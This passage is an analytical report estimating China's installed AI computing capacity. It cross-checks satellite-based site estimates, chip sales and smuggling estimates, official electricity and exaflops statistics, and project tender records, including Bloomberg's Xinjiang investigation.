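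This makes the comparison with Zhangbei a fair test of the chips, but it also means that a single local statistic lowers the estimate of Horinger's computing capacity by about a quarter. The three buildings hold about 107,000 H100e if Huawei has filled all its racks, and about 53,000 if it has filled only half. Epoch AI's entries for Zhangbei and VNET don't mention a discount for empty racks. At 76% occupancy, the estimate for VNET's campus would drop from 123,000 to 93,000 H100e, and most of its lead over Horinger would disappear.

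### Horinger and Colossus 2

Cottier and Bye found that Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's FAQ gives Colossus 2 a higher capacity of 1,475,000 H100e, which would put Horinger at 5.5%. The two sources probably give Colossus 2's capacity at different dates.

The FAQ also lists 1,246 MW of IT power for Colossus 2. By that figure, Colossus 2 has 7.3 times as much power in use as Horinger and gets 2.5 times as much computing from each megawatt. Most of the gap therefore comes from the size of the site, and the rest comes from better chips. The difference in size may itself be due to chip supply, because Huawei can't fill a larger campus without more chips.

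The overall gap between the two countries seems smaller than the comparison of Colossus 2 and Horinger suggests. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites estimates from Epoch AI that the US has about 70% of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15%, a ratio of a little under five. If the national and site ratios are both right, Colossus 2 makes up about three times as large a share of American capacity as Horinger does of Chinese capacity, though this is only approximate because the national shares are a year older than the site comparison. Comparing the biggest sites mostly shows how far each country concentrates its chips, which matters for training a very large model in one place. Tao also cites a RAND estimate that the US lead in high-performance clusters could be as much as tenfold.

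Cottier and Bye searched the major Chinese hubs and concluded that only VNET's campus and Huawei's in Wuhu are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Colossus 2 has 14 times Horinger's computing capacity, but only about nine times that of VNET's campus, which has 123,000 H100e.

Two newer projects are reported to be much bigger. *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (Global Times, 2026) reports that Envision's campus in Ulanqab has opened with a planned capacity of 2 GW. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) reports that the AI developer Z.ai has built a 1 GW data center with only Chinese chips and switched on part of it. Neither figure measures how much computing equipment is installed, but chip supply gives a rough upper limit. Filling 1 GW of IT power would take about 700,000 910Cs, more than three-quarters of all 910Cs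 sold by March 2026. James describes Z.ai as running several clusters of 10,000 chips, so unless it has a large supply of another Chinese chip, most of that 1 GW probably has no chips installed to use it.

### Counting from the supply side

An analyst can also count the chips that China has made or bought, without looking at buildings. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, shipped about 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs in 2025. Together these are equivalent to 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 450,000 to 620,000.

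That interval looks too narrow. Epoch AI chose SemiAnalysis's high count of 910Cs because it is the most detailed. The brokerage Bernstein estimated 350,000 of each chip, or only about 390,000 H100e. The US Commerce Department gave a figure of 200,000 Ascends of all types, though it may have meant only chips made entirely in China. Estimates for earlier years have also changed. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman used a reported 200,000 910Bs for 2024, and Epoch AI now uses 400,000.

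For 2026, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output at 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100e. The main limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data. US rules have restricted sales of HBM to China since December 2024, and Chinese manufacturers have only begun to make it in quantity. Epoch AI therefore estimates how many chips each source of memory can support:

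| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Chinese memory of a slower, more available type | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from the Chinese companies CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The stockpile calculation shows how fragile some of these numbers are. Epoch AI assumes that Chinese companies had bought 13 million stacks of HBM, with 16 GB each, before the rules took effect, and that 80% went to Huawei. It then subtracts what Huawei used for 300,000 910Bs (64 GB each) and 610,000 910Cs (128 GB each), allowing for a 20% loss in packaging:

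Huawei's stockpile: 13 million × 16 GB × 0.8 ≈ 166 million GB

Already used: (300,000 × 64 GB + 610,000 × 128 GB) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 122 million GB

Left for 2026: 45 million GB × 0.8 ÷ 128 GB ≈ 280,000 chips

The result is a small difference between two large numbers, so it is sensitive to Huawei's share of the stockpile. If Huawei had received 70% instead of 80%, the same calculation would leave enough for only about 150,000 chips. The other 150,000 910Cs in the table depend on an estimate of smuggled memory that Epoch AI calls highly speculative. Epoch AI counted revenue above a baseline at two distributors of Samsung memory that allegedly supply China as smuggling, and converted it to memory at $15 per GB.

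The total for 2026 is more certain than its parts, because the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei itself expects to ship 1.5 million chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's output of computing power at about 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the edges of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, it reaches only 6%. Once the memory stockpile runs out, presumably this year, Huawei will depend on Chinese and smuggled memory. Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM alone to support production of about 1 million H100e a year by 2028.

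### Licensed and smuggled chips

Legal imports are the easiest to count because Nvidia publishes its revenue. Epoch AI estimates how much of that revenue came from each type of chip, then divides that amount by the chip's price. For example, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the spring of 2025. At an average price of $11,400, that is about 400,000 chips. Epoch AI's price range of $10,000 to $13,000 gives between 350,000 and 460,000.

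ChinaTalk adds up all legal purchases since 2020 and gets about 460,000 H100e. Nearly half of that comes from H20s and a quarter from H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. The total leaves out the newly licensed H200s. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in its latest quarter would add 80,000 to 110,000 H100e, assuming $22,000 to $30,000 per chip, Epoch AI's 2025 price range for this generation.

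Smuggling leaves no sales records, so the number of smuggled chips has to be estimated. For 2024, ChinaTalk uses an estimate from the think tank CNAS of 140,000 chips, with a 90% range from 17,500 to 780,000. It counts each chip as one H100e because smugglers had a strong incentive to choose the best chips. For 2025, it ran its own simulation, drawing a value for each uncertain input 200,000 times. The median result was 312,000 H100e, with a range from 176,000 to 565,000.

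This estimate changed by 30% after reports of a single plot, by Supermicro executives, to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. The simulation's median had been 240,000 before then. Undiscovered cases could presumably change it again. It is also unclear how well smuggled chips work in large clusters, since Nvidia won't service them.

### Current totals

ChinaTalk's count from spring 2026 remains the most complete:

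| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made computing power. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, is next with about 70,000 H100 equivalents, followed by Cambricon with 44,000. Cambricon's total may be a little high because ChinaTalk counts 170,000 Cambricon chips, while Epoch AI estimates about 135,000 for 2024 and 2025 from the company's annual report.

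The range for the total comes from adding the four low ends together and the four high ends together. The total would reach either limit only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction, so this range is wider than a true 90% range if the errors are independent. Treating them as independent gives roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. The wider range may be safer, because some errors could be shared. ChinaTalk also does not subtract chips that have burned out.

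A second ChinaTalk estimate, by Nick Corvino, started from the computing power that Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and also came to about 2.8 million. The two authors worked independently and compared results only at the end. Their agreement is encouraging, but with uncertainties this large, two estimates can easily agree by chance, and ChinaTalk claims accuracy only to within an order of magnitude.

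About 1.8 million H100e were in China, excluding rented chips. ChinaTalk's Huawei figures match Epoch AI's sales estimates through the end of 2025, so they don't include Huawei's 2026 production. Adding Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 H100e for that production and about 100,000 for the licensed H200s gives roughly 2.8 million H100e inside China by the end of 2026, before any further smuggling or production by other Chinese companies. Some of these chips will still be on their way to a data center. Rented capacity may grow even faster, to 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027, according to a forecast in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026).

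### Do the two counts agree?

The site estimates are consistent with chip sales, since no site needs more chips than existed. Horinger and VNET's campus together would use about 29% of the 910Cs sold by March 2026, and Zhangbei would use about 14% of the H20s that China bought.

But the site count is much too incomplete to confirm the national total. The three sites add up to 236,000 H100e, or 13% of the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk estimated were in China in the spring. It would take 22 sites like Horinger to hold that many, and Cottier and Bye's search found only two others likely to be as large. The remaining chips could be in storage, in large sites that nobody has identified, or in smaller data centers, which Epoch AI says it can miss and which may hold many chips in total. ChinaTalk's estimate may also be too high.

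*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an earlier Epoch AI effort, compiled more than 500 systems worldwide from public data, so a longer list of sites is possible. That list would still not be a fully independent check on the supply count, because Epoch AI uses its sales estimates to decide which chips a Chinese site contains. If Huawei sold far fewer 910Cs than SemiAnalysis believes, the supply count would fall, and Epoch AI would also have to assume weaker chips or emptier racks at Horinger and Ulanqab.

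## Official figures for electricity and computing capacity

By Epoch AI's estimates, the sites at Zhangbei, Horinger and Ulanqab hold only about 13% of the computing power that ChinaTalk counted inside China. Chinese officials can more easily find the rest, because grid companies bill data centers for power and ministries can ask the owners what they have installed. The government publishes two national series, one for the electricity that internet data services use and one for the number of operations per second that computing centers can perform. Both can be used to check estimates based on satellite images and chip sales, although neither is a count of AI chips.

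### Electricity for internet data services

China's National Energy Administration reports electricity use every month, with a separate figure for internet data services. These used 9.9 billion kWh in July 2026, 40.1% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Power use up in EV charging sector* (2026). July has 744 hours, so the average power was:

9.9 billion kWh ÷ 744 hours ≈ 13.3 GW

This figure includes cooling and other overhead, so it corresponds to total facility power. If these data centers drew 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, as large AI sites typically do, they had 17 to 22 GW of capacity.

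In the first half of 2026, consumption was 44% higher than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China's Power Use Rises as AI, High-tech Industries Drive Demand* (2026). By October, the increase had fallen to 34.7%, according to the National Energy Administration's *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026). Consumption that month was again 9.9 billion kWh. Since cooling needs less power in October than in July, the servers themselves were probably using more. The total for January through October was 89.2 billion kWh, about 1% of all the electricity China used.

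The category covers only some of the country's data centers. In the National Bureau of Statistics' industrial classification, internet data services (code 6450) include big-data processing, cloud storage, cloud computing, blockchain and similar services. Fixed and mobile telecom services, search engines, online games and internet platforms have separate codes. Internet access (code 6410) includes facilities that connect data storage and processing to the internet, so some data-center landlords could fall under that code.

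The electricity figure therefore depends on how grid companies classify their customers, and the monthly release does not include the classification rules. If they classify by the owner's main business, a server hall owned by China Mobile counts as telecommunications and one owned by a bank counts as finance, while an identical hall owned by a cloud company counts as internet data services. The internet data services category also includes much that has little to do with AI, such as ordinary cloud storage.

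Internet data services seem to account for only about 40% of the electricity that computing uses in China. Zhao, Fan and Han, in *China’s AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid*, estimate that all computing in the country used 196 billion kWh in 2025, up from 82.4 billion in 2019. The growth rates in the monthly series imply that internet data services used about 63 billion kWh in the first ten months of 2025, and probably about 78 billion over the full year. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, expects all computing to use 500 billion kWh in 2030, or 700 billion if AI grows explosively. These forecasts correspond to an average of 57 or 80 GW, and comparing them directly with the 13.3 GW would greatly exaggerate the expected growth.

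The national electricity figure is a poor guide to the number of AI chips. Suppose everything in the category were an AI data center with Horinger's mix of Huawei chips, which provides about 476 H100e per megawatt of IT power. At a PUE of 1.3, 13.3 GW would support 10.2 GW of servers, or 4.9 million H100e. That is 2.7 times ChinaTalk's count for chips inside China. Even this total isn't a strict upper limit, because some AI chips are in data centers outside the category, and servers rarely draw their full rated power.

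### Provinces and cities

Local figures are more useful because an observer can compare them with known buildings. Caixin Global reports electricity use in Ulanqab from the city's statistics bureau. Inner Mongolia News' *算力规模全国第一后* (2026) covers the western Inner Mongolia grid, which serves both Ulanqab and Hohhot. *前10月全社会用电量同比增长3.7% 制造业不断向新而行* (2026), from the state broadcaster CCTV, gives the figure for Gui'an New Area, the main data-center district in Guizhou. Zhao and colleagues report a figure for Datong, a coal city in Shanxi province.

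| Place | Label in the source | Period | Electricity use | Growth in a year | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Inner Mongolia grid | Computing industry | January–June 2026 | 4.8 billion kWh | 79% | 1.10 GW |
| Ulanqab | Internet data services | January–June 2026 | 4.0 billion kWh | 85% | 0.92 GW |
| Gui'an New Area | Data centers | January–October 2026 | 3.4 billion kWh | 41% | 0.46 GW |
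| Datong | Computing industry | 2025 | Over 6 billion kWh | About 40% | 0.68 GW |

Xinhua reports that Ulanqab's computing industry used 4.3 billion kWh of electricity in 2025. Datong's used about 40% more, though an observer relying on announcements of new AI projects would probably have looked at Ulanqab first. But Datong's consumption does not show how many AI chips it has, because older cloud servers also use a lot of power.

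The labels make comparisons risky, even for one city. Caixin Global's figures imply that Ulanqab used about 2.2 billion kWh in the first half of 2025. Subtracting this from Xinhua's full-year total leaves 2.1 billion for the second half. Consumption would then have been roughly flat during 2025 and nearly doubled in the first half of 2026. Nationally, internet data services used over a quarter more electricity in the second half of 2025 than in the first. New buildings may have started operating in Ulanqab around the turn of the year, but it is also quite possible that "computing industry" and "internet data services" cover different customers.

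Guizhou's figures are similarly hard to interpret. S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026) reports that electricity use in 2025 rose 95% for internet data services across the province and 56.9% at Huawei's cloud data center in Gui'an. The slower growth in Gui'an in 2026 could mean that the province's growth has slowed, or only that Gui'an differs from the province as a whole.

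CCTV also reports that AI computing made up 98% of Guizhou's computing capacity at the end of October 2026. AI's share of the data centers' electricity use could be much lower, because an AI chip performs far more operations per second than an ordinary processor. A few halls full of AI chips can supply nearly all of a province's computing capacity while ordinary servers still use much of the electricity.

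### National totals in exaflops

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology regularly announces a national total for "intelligent computing capacity", meaning computing capacity for AI. It reported a total of 788 exaflops for the end of June 2025, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). In April 2026, it announced 1,882 exaflops for the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). The latest total is 2,592 exaflops for the end of September, up 146% in a year, according to Zhou and Zhao's *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (2026).

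None of these announcements specifies the number format, which can greatly change the figure. According to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), the ministry put the country's total computing power at 280 exaflops at the end of 2024, of which 90 were for AI. Three months later, its figure for AI was 748 exaflops. China can't have added seven times its existing AI capacity in three months, so the ministry almost certainly changed the format. The older figures are consistent with the 32-bit format used for the national goal of 300 exaflops for 2025.

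The newer figures are probably in 16-bit format. Tao gives the 788 exaflops as 16-bit, and Huxiu's *什么是乌兰察布？* (2026) does the same for a total of 2.45 million petaflops in July 2026. The H100's speed in each format gives the conversion:

H100e = petaflops ÷ 0.99 if the total is 16-bit

H100e = petaflops ÷ 1.979 if the total is 8-bit

So a 16-bit petaflop equals about one H100e, and an 8-bit petaflop equals about half of one. The 8-bit conversion assumes that the other chips in the total also run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

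| Date | Official total | H100e if 16-bit | H100e if 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 exaflops | 796,000 | 398,000 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 exaflops | 1.61 million | 803,000 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 exaflops | 1.90 million | 951,000 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 exaflops | 2.21 million | 1.10 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 exaflops | 2.62 million | 1.31 million |

CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports the December total, which comes from the National Data Administration rather than the ministry. CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power* (2026) reports the ministry's total for June 2026.

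Format differences also explain part of the gap reported in The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026). The article compared the 1,882 exaflops with the Chinese machines on the Top500 list, a public ranking of supercomputers. The list uses a more demanding standard, under which the 1,882 exaflops would be between 120 and 230, so the difference in standards accounts for a factor of 8 to 16. Most of the remaining gap exists because the list includes only a small part of China's computing power, and China has stopped submitting details of its most advanced machines.

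ChinaTalk's count of chips is a better comparison. ChinaTalk estimated that China had about 1.8 million H100e, mostly from chips sold by the end of 2025. The official total for that date is equivalent to 1.61 million if it is stated at 16-bit precision and 803,000 if it is stated at 8-bit. The 16-bit figure fits the count well, but the 8-bit figure would be hard to reconcile with it, because even the low ends of ChinaTalk's ranges for legal imports, smuggled chips and Chinese-made chips add up to 1.15 million.

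The close match could still be partly luck. The official total may omit smuggled chips, which companies have a reason not to report, and without those chips ChinaTalk's count falls to about 1.4 million. The official total may also include older chips that ChinaTalk left out, while ChinaTalk counted some chips still in warehouses. But the official series and the sales estimates appear to come from different information, so their agreement is more valuable than agreement between two estimates that both rely on Huawei's reported sales.

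The official growth rate is less convincing. If the total grew by 146% to 2,592 exaflops, it was about 1,054 exaflops a year earlier, in September 2025. It would then have risen by 536 exaflops, or about 540,000 H100e, in the last three months of 2025. That is slightly more than Epoch AI estimates Huawei shipped in all of 2025. Smuggled chips and other Chinese manufacturers could have supplied part of the increase, and companies may have switched on chips they had bought earlier. But the agencies may also have begun counting facilities that the earlier total missed.

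Part of the jump may come from combining two agencies' figures. In August 2025, the National Data Administration's total was 780,000 petaflops, almost the same as the ministry's, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025). But Internet Info Agency (2026) quotes the head of the National Institute of Data Development as putting capacity at 2.4 million petaflops at the end of June 2026, 10% above the ministry's figure for the same date. The difference is more than 200,000 H100e, over twice Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus. If the administration's December figure was also 10% higher than the ministry's would have been, the increase in late 2025 would shrink to about 400,000 H100e, still three-quarters of Huawei's output for the year.

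It is unclear how either agency arrives at its total. CAICT, which belongs to the ministry, estimated general-purpose computing power from servers alone in its *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021). A government platform now monitors 1,129 computing facilities, according to CCPIT, but it can assign work to only 110,000 petaflops of their capacity, or 7% of the national total for the end of 2025.

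The electricity series offers a rough check on the growth in capacity. Between June 2025 and June 2026, the ministry's total rose by 177%, while electricity use by internet data services rose by only about 40%. These rates look incompatible, but the absolute increases are not. The extra capacity comes to 1.41 million H100e at 16-bit. With Horinger's mix of chips and the PUE of 1.34 that CCPIT reports for very large data centers:

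1.41 million H100e ÷ 476 H100e per MW ≈ 3.0 GW of IT power

3.0 GW × 1.34 ≈ 4.0 GW of total facility power

At 60 to 80% of capacity, these data centers would draw 2.4 to 3.2 GW on average. Internet data services drew 3.8 GW more in July 2026 than a year earlier, which is enough to run all the new chips. The increase would be too small if most of the chips did as little computing per watt as the H20, because the data centers would then need an extra 6 to 8 GW. The increase also does not show that the new chips were running, because other cloud services could have used the electricity.

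According to the ministry's announcement for June 2026, China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each, which means at least 520,000 chips in large sites. If those 520,000 chips were all Huawei 910Cs, they would equal about 400,000 H100e, more than Epoch AI's estimates for Zhangbei, Horinger and VNET's Ulanqab campus combined. Some of the chips missing from the site count are therefore probably in large data centers that outsiders have not identified or analyzed.

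### Inner Mongolia's total

Inner Mongolia's computing capacity rose from 94,000 petaflops at the end of 2024 to 237,000 a year later and 363,000 in August 2026, according to Inner Mongolia News' *云起乌兰察布，乘势！* (2026).

A remark by a vice mayor of Ulanqab helps to settle which number format these figures use. He said that his city had 165,000 petaflops in mid-2026, or 8.7% of the national total, according to Inner Mongolia News. This implies a national total of about 1,897 exaflops, very close to the ministry's 1,882 for March, so he probably used the ministry's format. The region's figure is very likely in that format too, since it appears to include Ulanqab's without conversion.

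Inner Mongolia's August figure is therefore better read as 16-bit, which makes it 367,000 H100e, or about 15% of the national total at the time. On that reading, the region has not overtaken the old national goal of 300 exaflops. The ministry's figure for AI rose about eightfold when it apparently switched from 32-bit to 16-bit. By that ratio, Inner Mongolia's 363 exaflops would be about 44 in the format used for the goal.

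The regional total reported in mid-2026, 315,000 petaflops, equals the sum of the figures reported for the two main clusters: 165,000 for Ulanqab and 150,000 for the Horinger district near Hohhot. Either the rest of the region had almost no computing capacity, or officials left it out. Some of the figures may also have been out of date, since Lian (2026) gave just over 125,000 petaflops for the whole of Hohhot that June, less than the figure for Horinger alone.

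By August, the region had added another 48,000 petaflops. Ulanqab's figure had risen by only 7,000, so the other 41,000 presumably came from Horinger. Satellite images fit this surprisingly well. Epoch AI first saw Huawei's fifth building there in operation on August 18, and the building's share of its estimate for the campus is about 39,000 petaflops at 16-bit. The match may be a coincidence, since other Horinger data centers could also have added capacity in those weeks, but it is what one would expect if the regional figures followed real buildings.

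### Ulanqab as a cross-check

Ulanqab is the best place to compare official figures because the city has published them for electricity, racks and computing capacity. In *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes*, Zhang (2026) cites local authorities who reported that 720,000 server racks had been built by late October 2026 and that 460,000 of them were in operation. The city's computing capacity was 190,000 petaflops.

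| Official figure | Period or date | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 billion kWh | January–June 2026 | Average power of 0.92 GW |
| 460,000 racks in operation | Late October 2026 | 2.0 kW per rack, using the 0.92 GW |
| 190,000 petaflops | Late October 2026 | 192,000 H100e at 16-bit, 96,000 at 8-bit |

The first half of 2026 had 4,344 hours, so 4.0 billion kWh is an average of 0.92 GW. Dividing this by 460,000 racks gives 2.0 kW per rack, including cooling. Science and Technology Daily's *内蒙古乌兰察布* (2026) puts the city's PUE below 1.2, so the servers in an average rack would have used about 1.7 kW.

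That is far too little for a rack full of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that a single Huawei 910C needs about 1.5 kW of IT power, so the average rack could run only one. The racks in the figure therefore cannot all be metal cabinets packed with AI servers.

It makes more sense if officials count racks as units of power capacity, or if most of the racks hold ordinary servers. China had 10.85 million "standard racks" in working data centers in mid-2025, according to Huanqiu. Zhao and colleagues' figure of 196 billion kWh for 2025 corresponds to an average of 22.4 GW, or 2.1 kW per rack, so Ulanqab is close to the national average. Xinhua's *风光蓄势 绿算潮起* (2026) reports agreements for future projects in the city totaling more than 7 million racks and 25 GW of IT power, still only about 3.6 kW per rack.

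The rack count is from October, but the electricity figure covers the first half of the year. Some of those racks were probably not running earlier in the year, so the first-half average was likely above 2.0 kW per rack. Xinhua reported an expected 9 billion kWh for all of 2026. If that is right, the city would use 5 billion kWh in the second half, an average of 1.13 GW, or 2.5 kW for each of the 460,000 racks. The figures may also cover different areas, since Zhang gives the rack counts in a passage about the Chahar development zone and the petaflops for the whole city.

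The vice mayor's computing capacity figure of 165,000 petaflops for mid-2026 is the closest match to the electricity data. At 16-bit, that is about 167,000 H100e. This capacity would need about 350 MW of IT power with Horinger's chips, or about 880 MW with H20s, of which the servers would draw 530 to 710 MW on average. The city's electricity use allowed an average of about 770 MW for all servers, which was enough in both cases.

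The city's electricity use is therefore consistent with its reported computing capacity, but it doesn't show whether that figure is 16-bit or 8-bit, since an 8-bit total would need only half as much power. Epoch AI estimates VNET's Ulanqab campus alone at 123,000 H100e. If the official figure were 8-bit, the whole city would have had only 96,000 H100e in October. Either the official figure is 16-bit or Epoch AI has assumed the wrong chips for VNET.

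Ulanqab's shares of the national totals are also plausible. The city accounted for 8.1% of the electricity used nationally for internet data services in the first half of 2026, and for 7.6% of the ministry's national total for AI computing capacity at the end of June. The two shares would be unlikely to match this closely if the city had made up its capacity figure, but they could still match if all cities exaggerated by a similar proportion.

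The electricity, rack and capacity figures for Ulanqab can be consistent if "rack" does not mean a cabinet full of AI chips. The city would then have roughly 170,000 to 190,000 H100e and many ordinary servers. Ordinary servers are expected there because Huawei opened a data center in the city more than a decade ago, and Apple also has one.

The electricity and capacity figures are hard to reconcile once Horinger is included. The western Inner Mongolia grid reported that its entire computing industry used 4.8 billion kWh in the first half of 2026. Subtracting Ulanqab's 4.0 billion leaves only 0.8 billion kWh, or an average of 184 MW, for Horinger and everywhere else on the grid. Yet Horinger claimed 150,000 petaflops, nearly as many as Ulanqab.

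If Horinger's capacity is measured at 16-bit and uses Huawei's chips, it would require about 320 MW of IT power. The district would draw roughly 230 to 310 MW on average at a PUE of 1.2. Capacity that opened late in the period would explain some of the shortfall, but this estimate also leaves no electricity for ordinary servers. If Horinger's petaflops are 8-bit, the requirement would halve and the conflict would disappear, but Horinger's figure would then use a different format from the one that the national and Ulanqab figures suggest.

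A difference in categories is a more likely explanation. Horinger's 62 computing centers include those of China's three main telecom operators and several large banks. If the grid company counts these as telecommunications and finance, much of Horinger's electricity would be missing from the computing industry's total, while local officials would still count the chips. Horinger may also have overstated its capacity, and the available figures do not rule this out.

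### Why capacity is easier to overstate than electricity

Ulanqab's leaders have an incentive to report high numbers. The city calls itself China's future "Token Capital", after the units of text that AI models process, and its mayor wants to exceed one million petaflops during the five-year plan that ends in 2030. A large, fast-growing total helps attract companies and shows the leaders' superiors that the city is meeting its goals.

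Officials can make a total look larger without inventing anything. They can report computing capacity in a number format that gives a higher figure, count a building's full planned capacity on the day it opens, or emphasize signed agreements. By October 2026, Ulanqab had agreements for about 15 times as many racks as were in operation. National Business Daily's *乌兰察布为何成AI算力新枢纽？* (2026) reports that many of the data centers its reporters saw there that August were still under construction.

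The figures also change in ways that are hard to follow. On June 24, 2026, Inner Mongolia Daily's *绿能澎湃、算力奔腾，乌兰察布凭什么？* (2026) gave Ulanqab's capacity as 172,000 petaflops, although the vice mayor's figure for mid-2026 was 165,000. The total was 190,000 in mid-October, up 112% from a year earlier, and 220,000 in mid-November, up 85%. Those growth rates imply that the city had about 90,000 petaflops in October 2025 and 119,000 a month later. A jump of a third in one month is possible, and Epoch AI counts several buildings at VNET's campus as starting up that November, but outside observers could not distinguish such a jump from a revision of the older figures.

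Electricity figures are harder to inflate. A data center pays for its power, so its owner and the grid company both have records of how much it used. Total consumption must also roughly match what power plants generated, after losses. An official who wanted to overstate data-center consumption would have to take the difference from another category or raise the city's total. To inflate the meter reading itself, someone would have to buy electricity and waste it.

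The classification of electricity users is a weaker point in these figures. If a grid company reclassified a large telecom data center under internet data services, that category's reported electricity use would grow even if no chips were added. This could happen for innocent reasons, and outsiders would struggle to notice it in a monthly total.

Official electricity statistics could also leave out a growing share of the power data centers use, because it is unclear whether they include power that bypasses the public grid. In Ulanqab, Centrin Data has built wind and solar plants with a 16-kilometer line straight to its data center. Zhang reports that the site should use 848 million kWh of this power a year, more than 9% of the 9 billion kWh Xinhua expected the city's computing industry to use in 2026. Science and Technology Daily reports that the city has approved 14 such direct-supply projects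 with 5.46 GW of wind and solar capacity.

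## Tenders, investment approvals and company filings

Project documents can sometimes link chips to a particular building or buyer, which official statistics can't do because they are citywide totals. A Chinese data center leaves public records at several points between proposal and operation, and a few of them list the chips by model and quantity. But most of the records describe plans, and the people behind those plans often have a reason to make them look large.

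### The documents in order

| Document | Who publishes it | What it typically lists | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment approval | Local planning officials | Investor, place, cost, planned capacity, sometimes chips | The project may go ahead |
| Land and energy review | Land and planning officials | Plot, floor area, expected electricity use | The developer has a site and permission to use that much power |
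| Tender | The buyer or its agent | Equipment wanted, budget, deadline | Someone wants to buy the equipment |
| Contract award | The buyer or its agent | Supplier, price, sometimes chip models | A supplier has promised to deliver |
| Completion filing | Local construction officials | Building, builder, date | The building has passed a construction step |
| Stock-exchange disclosure | A listed company | Investment, contracts, delays | The company has told its investors |

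For many company-funded projects, the first "approval" is only a registration, in which the developer describes its plan to local officials in its own words. If the record lists 5,000 H100s, that figure comes from the developer, and the officials may never have asked where the chips would come from.

The energy review is the best early guide to a project's size, because expected electricity use converts directly into power. A project approved to use 1 billion kWh a year would draw 114 MW on average.

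An award is much better evidence than a tender that the chips exist, because a tender can fail to attract a supplier. *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) notes that Chinese law requires public buyers to verify that a supplier can fulfill an order before they announce the winner. An award still does not prove that the chips were delivered.

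A completion filing, like the one Epoch AI used to date a building at Horinger, covers the building but not the servers. Stock-exchange disclosures can come at any stage of a project. A listed company's figures are somewhat more trustworthy than those in a county's press release because the company risks penalties if it misleads investors, but unlisted companies don't have to publish figures. A tenant that rents a finished hall may leave no approval or land record either.

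### Bloomberg's investigation in Xinjiang

In July 2025, Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* analyzed investment approvals, tenders and company filings, and found that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centers in the country's western deserts. Local governments in Xinjiang and neighboring Qinghai had approved 39 projects in the last quarter of 2024, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. By June 2025, at least seven of them were under construction or had reached the tender stage for AI computing services.

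The chips were H100s and H200s, which required a US license to export to China at the time. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that the projects needed over 14,000 servers, which fits the usual eight chips per server. About 70% of the capacity, or roughly 80,500 chips, was to go into one state-owned compound in Yiwu, a county in the Hami region of eastern Xinjiang. Nyocor, an energy company from Tianjin, planned one of the larger projects elsewhere, with 625 servers containing about 5,000 H100s, and wanted to start with 250 servers.

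The Yiwu compound alone would have held about as much computing power as Epoch AI later estimated for Huawei's three working buildings at Horinger. With Epoch AI's usual allowance for the rest of the server equipment, 80,500 H100s need roughly 100 MW of IT power.

Bloomberg examined documents before visiting Yiwu. In *China's Got Big Plans for AI* (2025), a Bloomberg podcast about the investigation, the reporter James Mayger describes traveling there on a lead from Andy Lin's data team. Bloomberg confirmed that builders were at work outside the town, but it could not see which chips the buildings would hold. It asked eight data-center operators in Yiwu for interviews. Some ignored the request, others refused, and the rest agreed but canceled at short notice. None of the documents showed how the companies would get the chips, and neither the companies nor the officials would explain it when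 Bloomberg asked.

Bloomberg said explicitly that it had found no evidence that China had collected, or could collect, 115,000 banned chips. Later reports did not always keep this caveat. Asia Business Daily presented the plan as a purchase in its headline, *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*, although it asked in the article whether China could get the chips at all.

People familiar with US investigations into chip smuggling were also doubtful, and told Bloomberg they hadn't known about the Xinjiang projects. They believed there were banned chips in China, but knew of no smuggling network that could obtain more than 100,000 of them and send them to one place. Two senior Biden administration officials estimated that there were about 25,000 restricted chips in all of China, though most of Bloomberg's sources said the US government had no agreed estimate.

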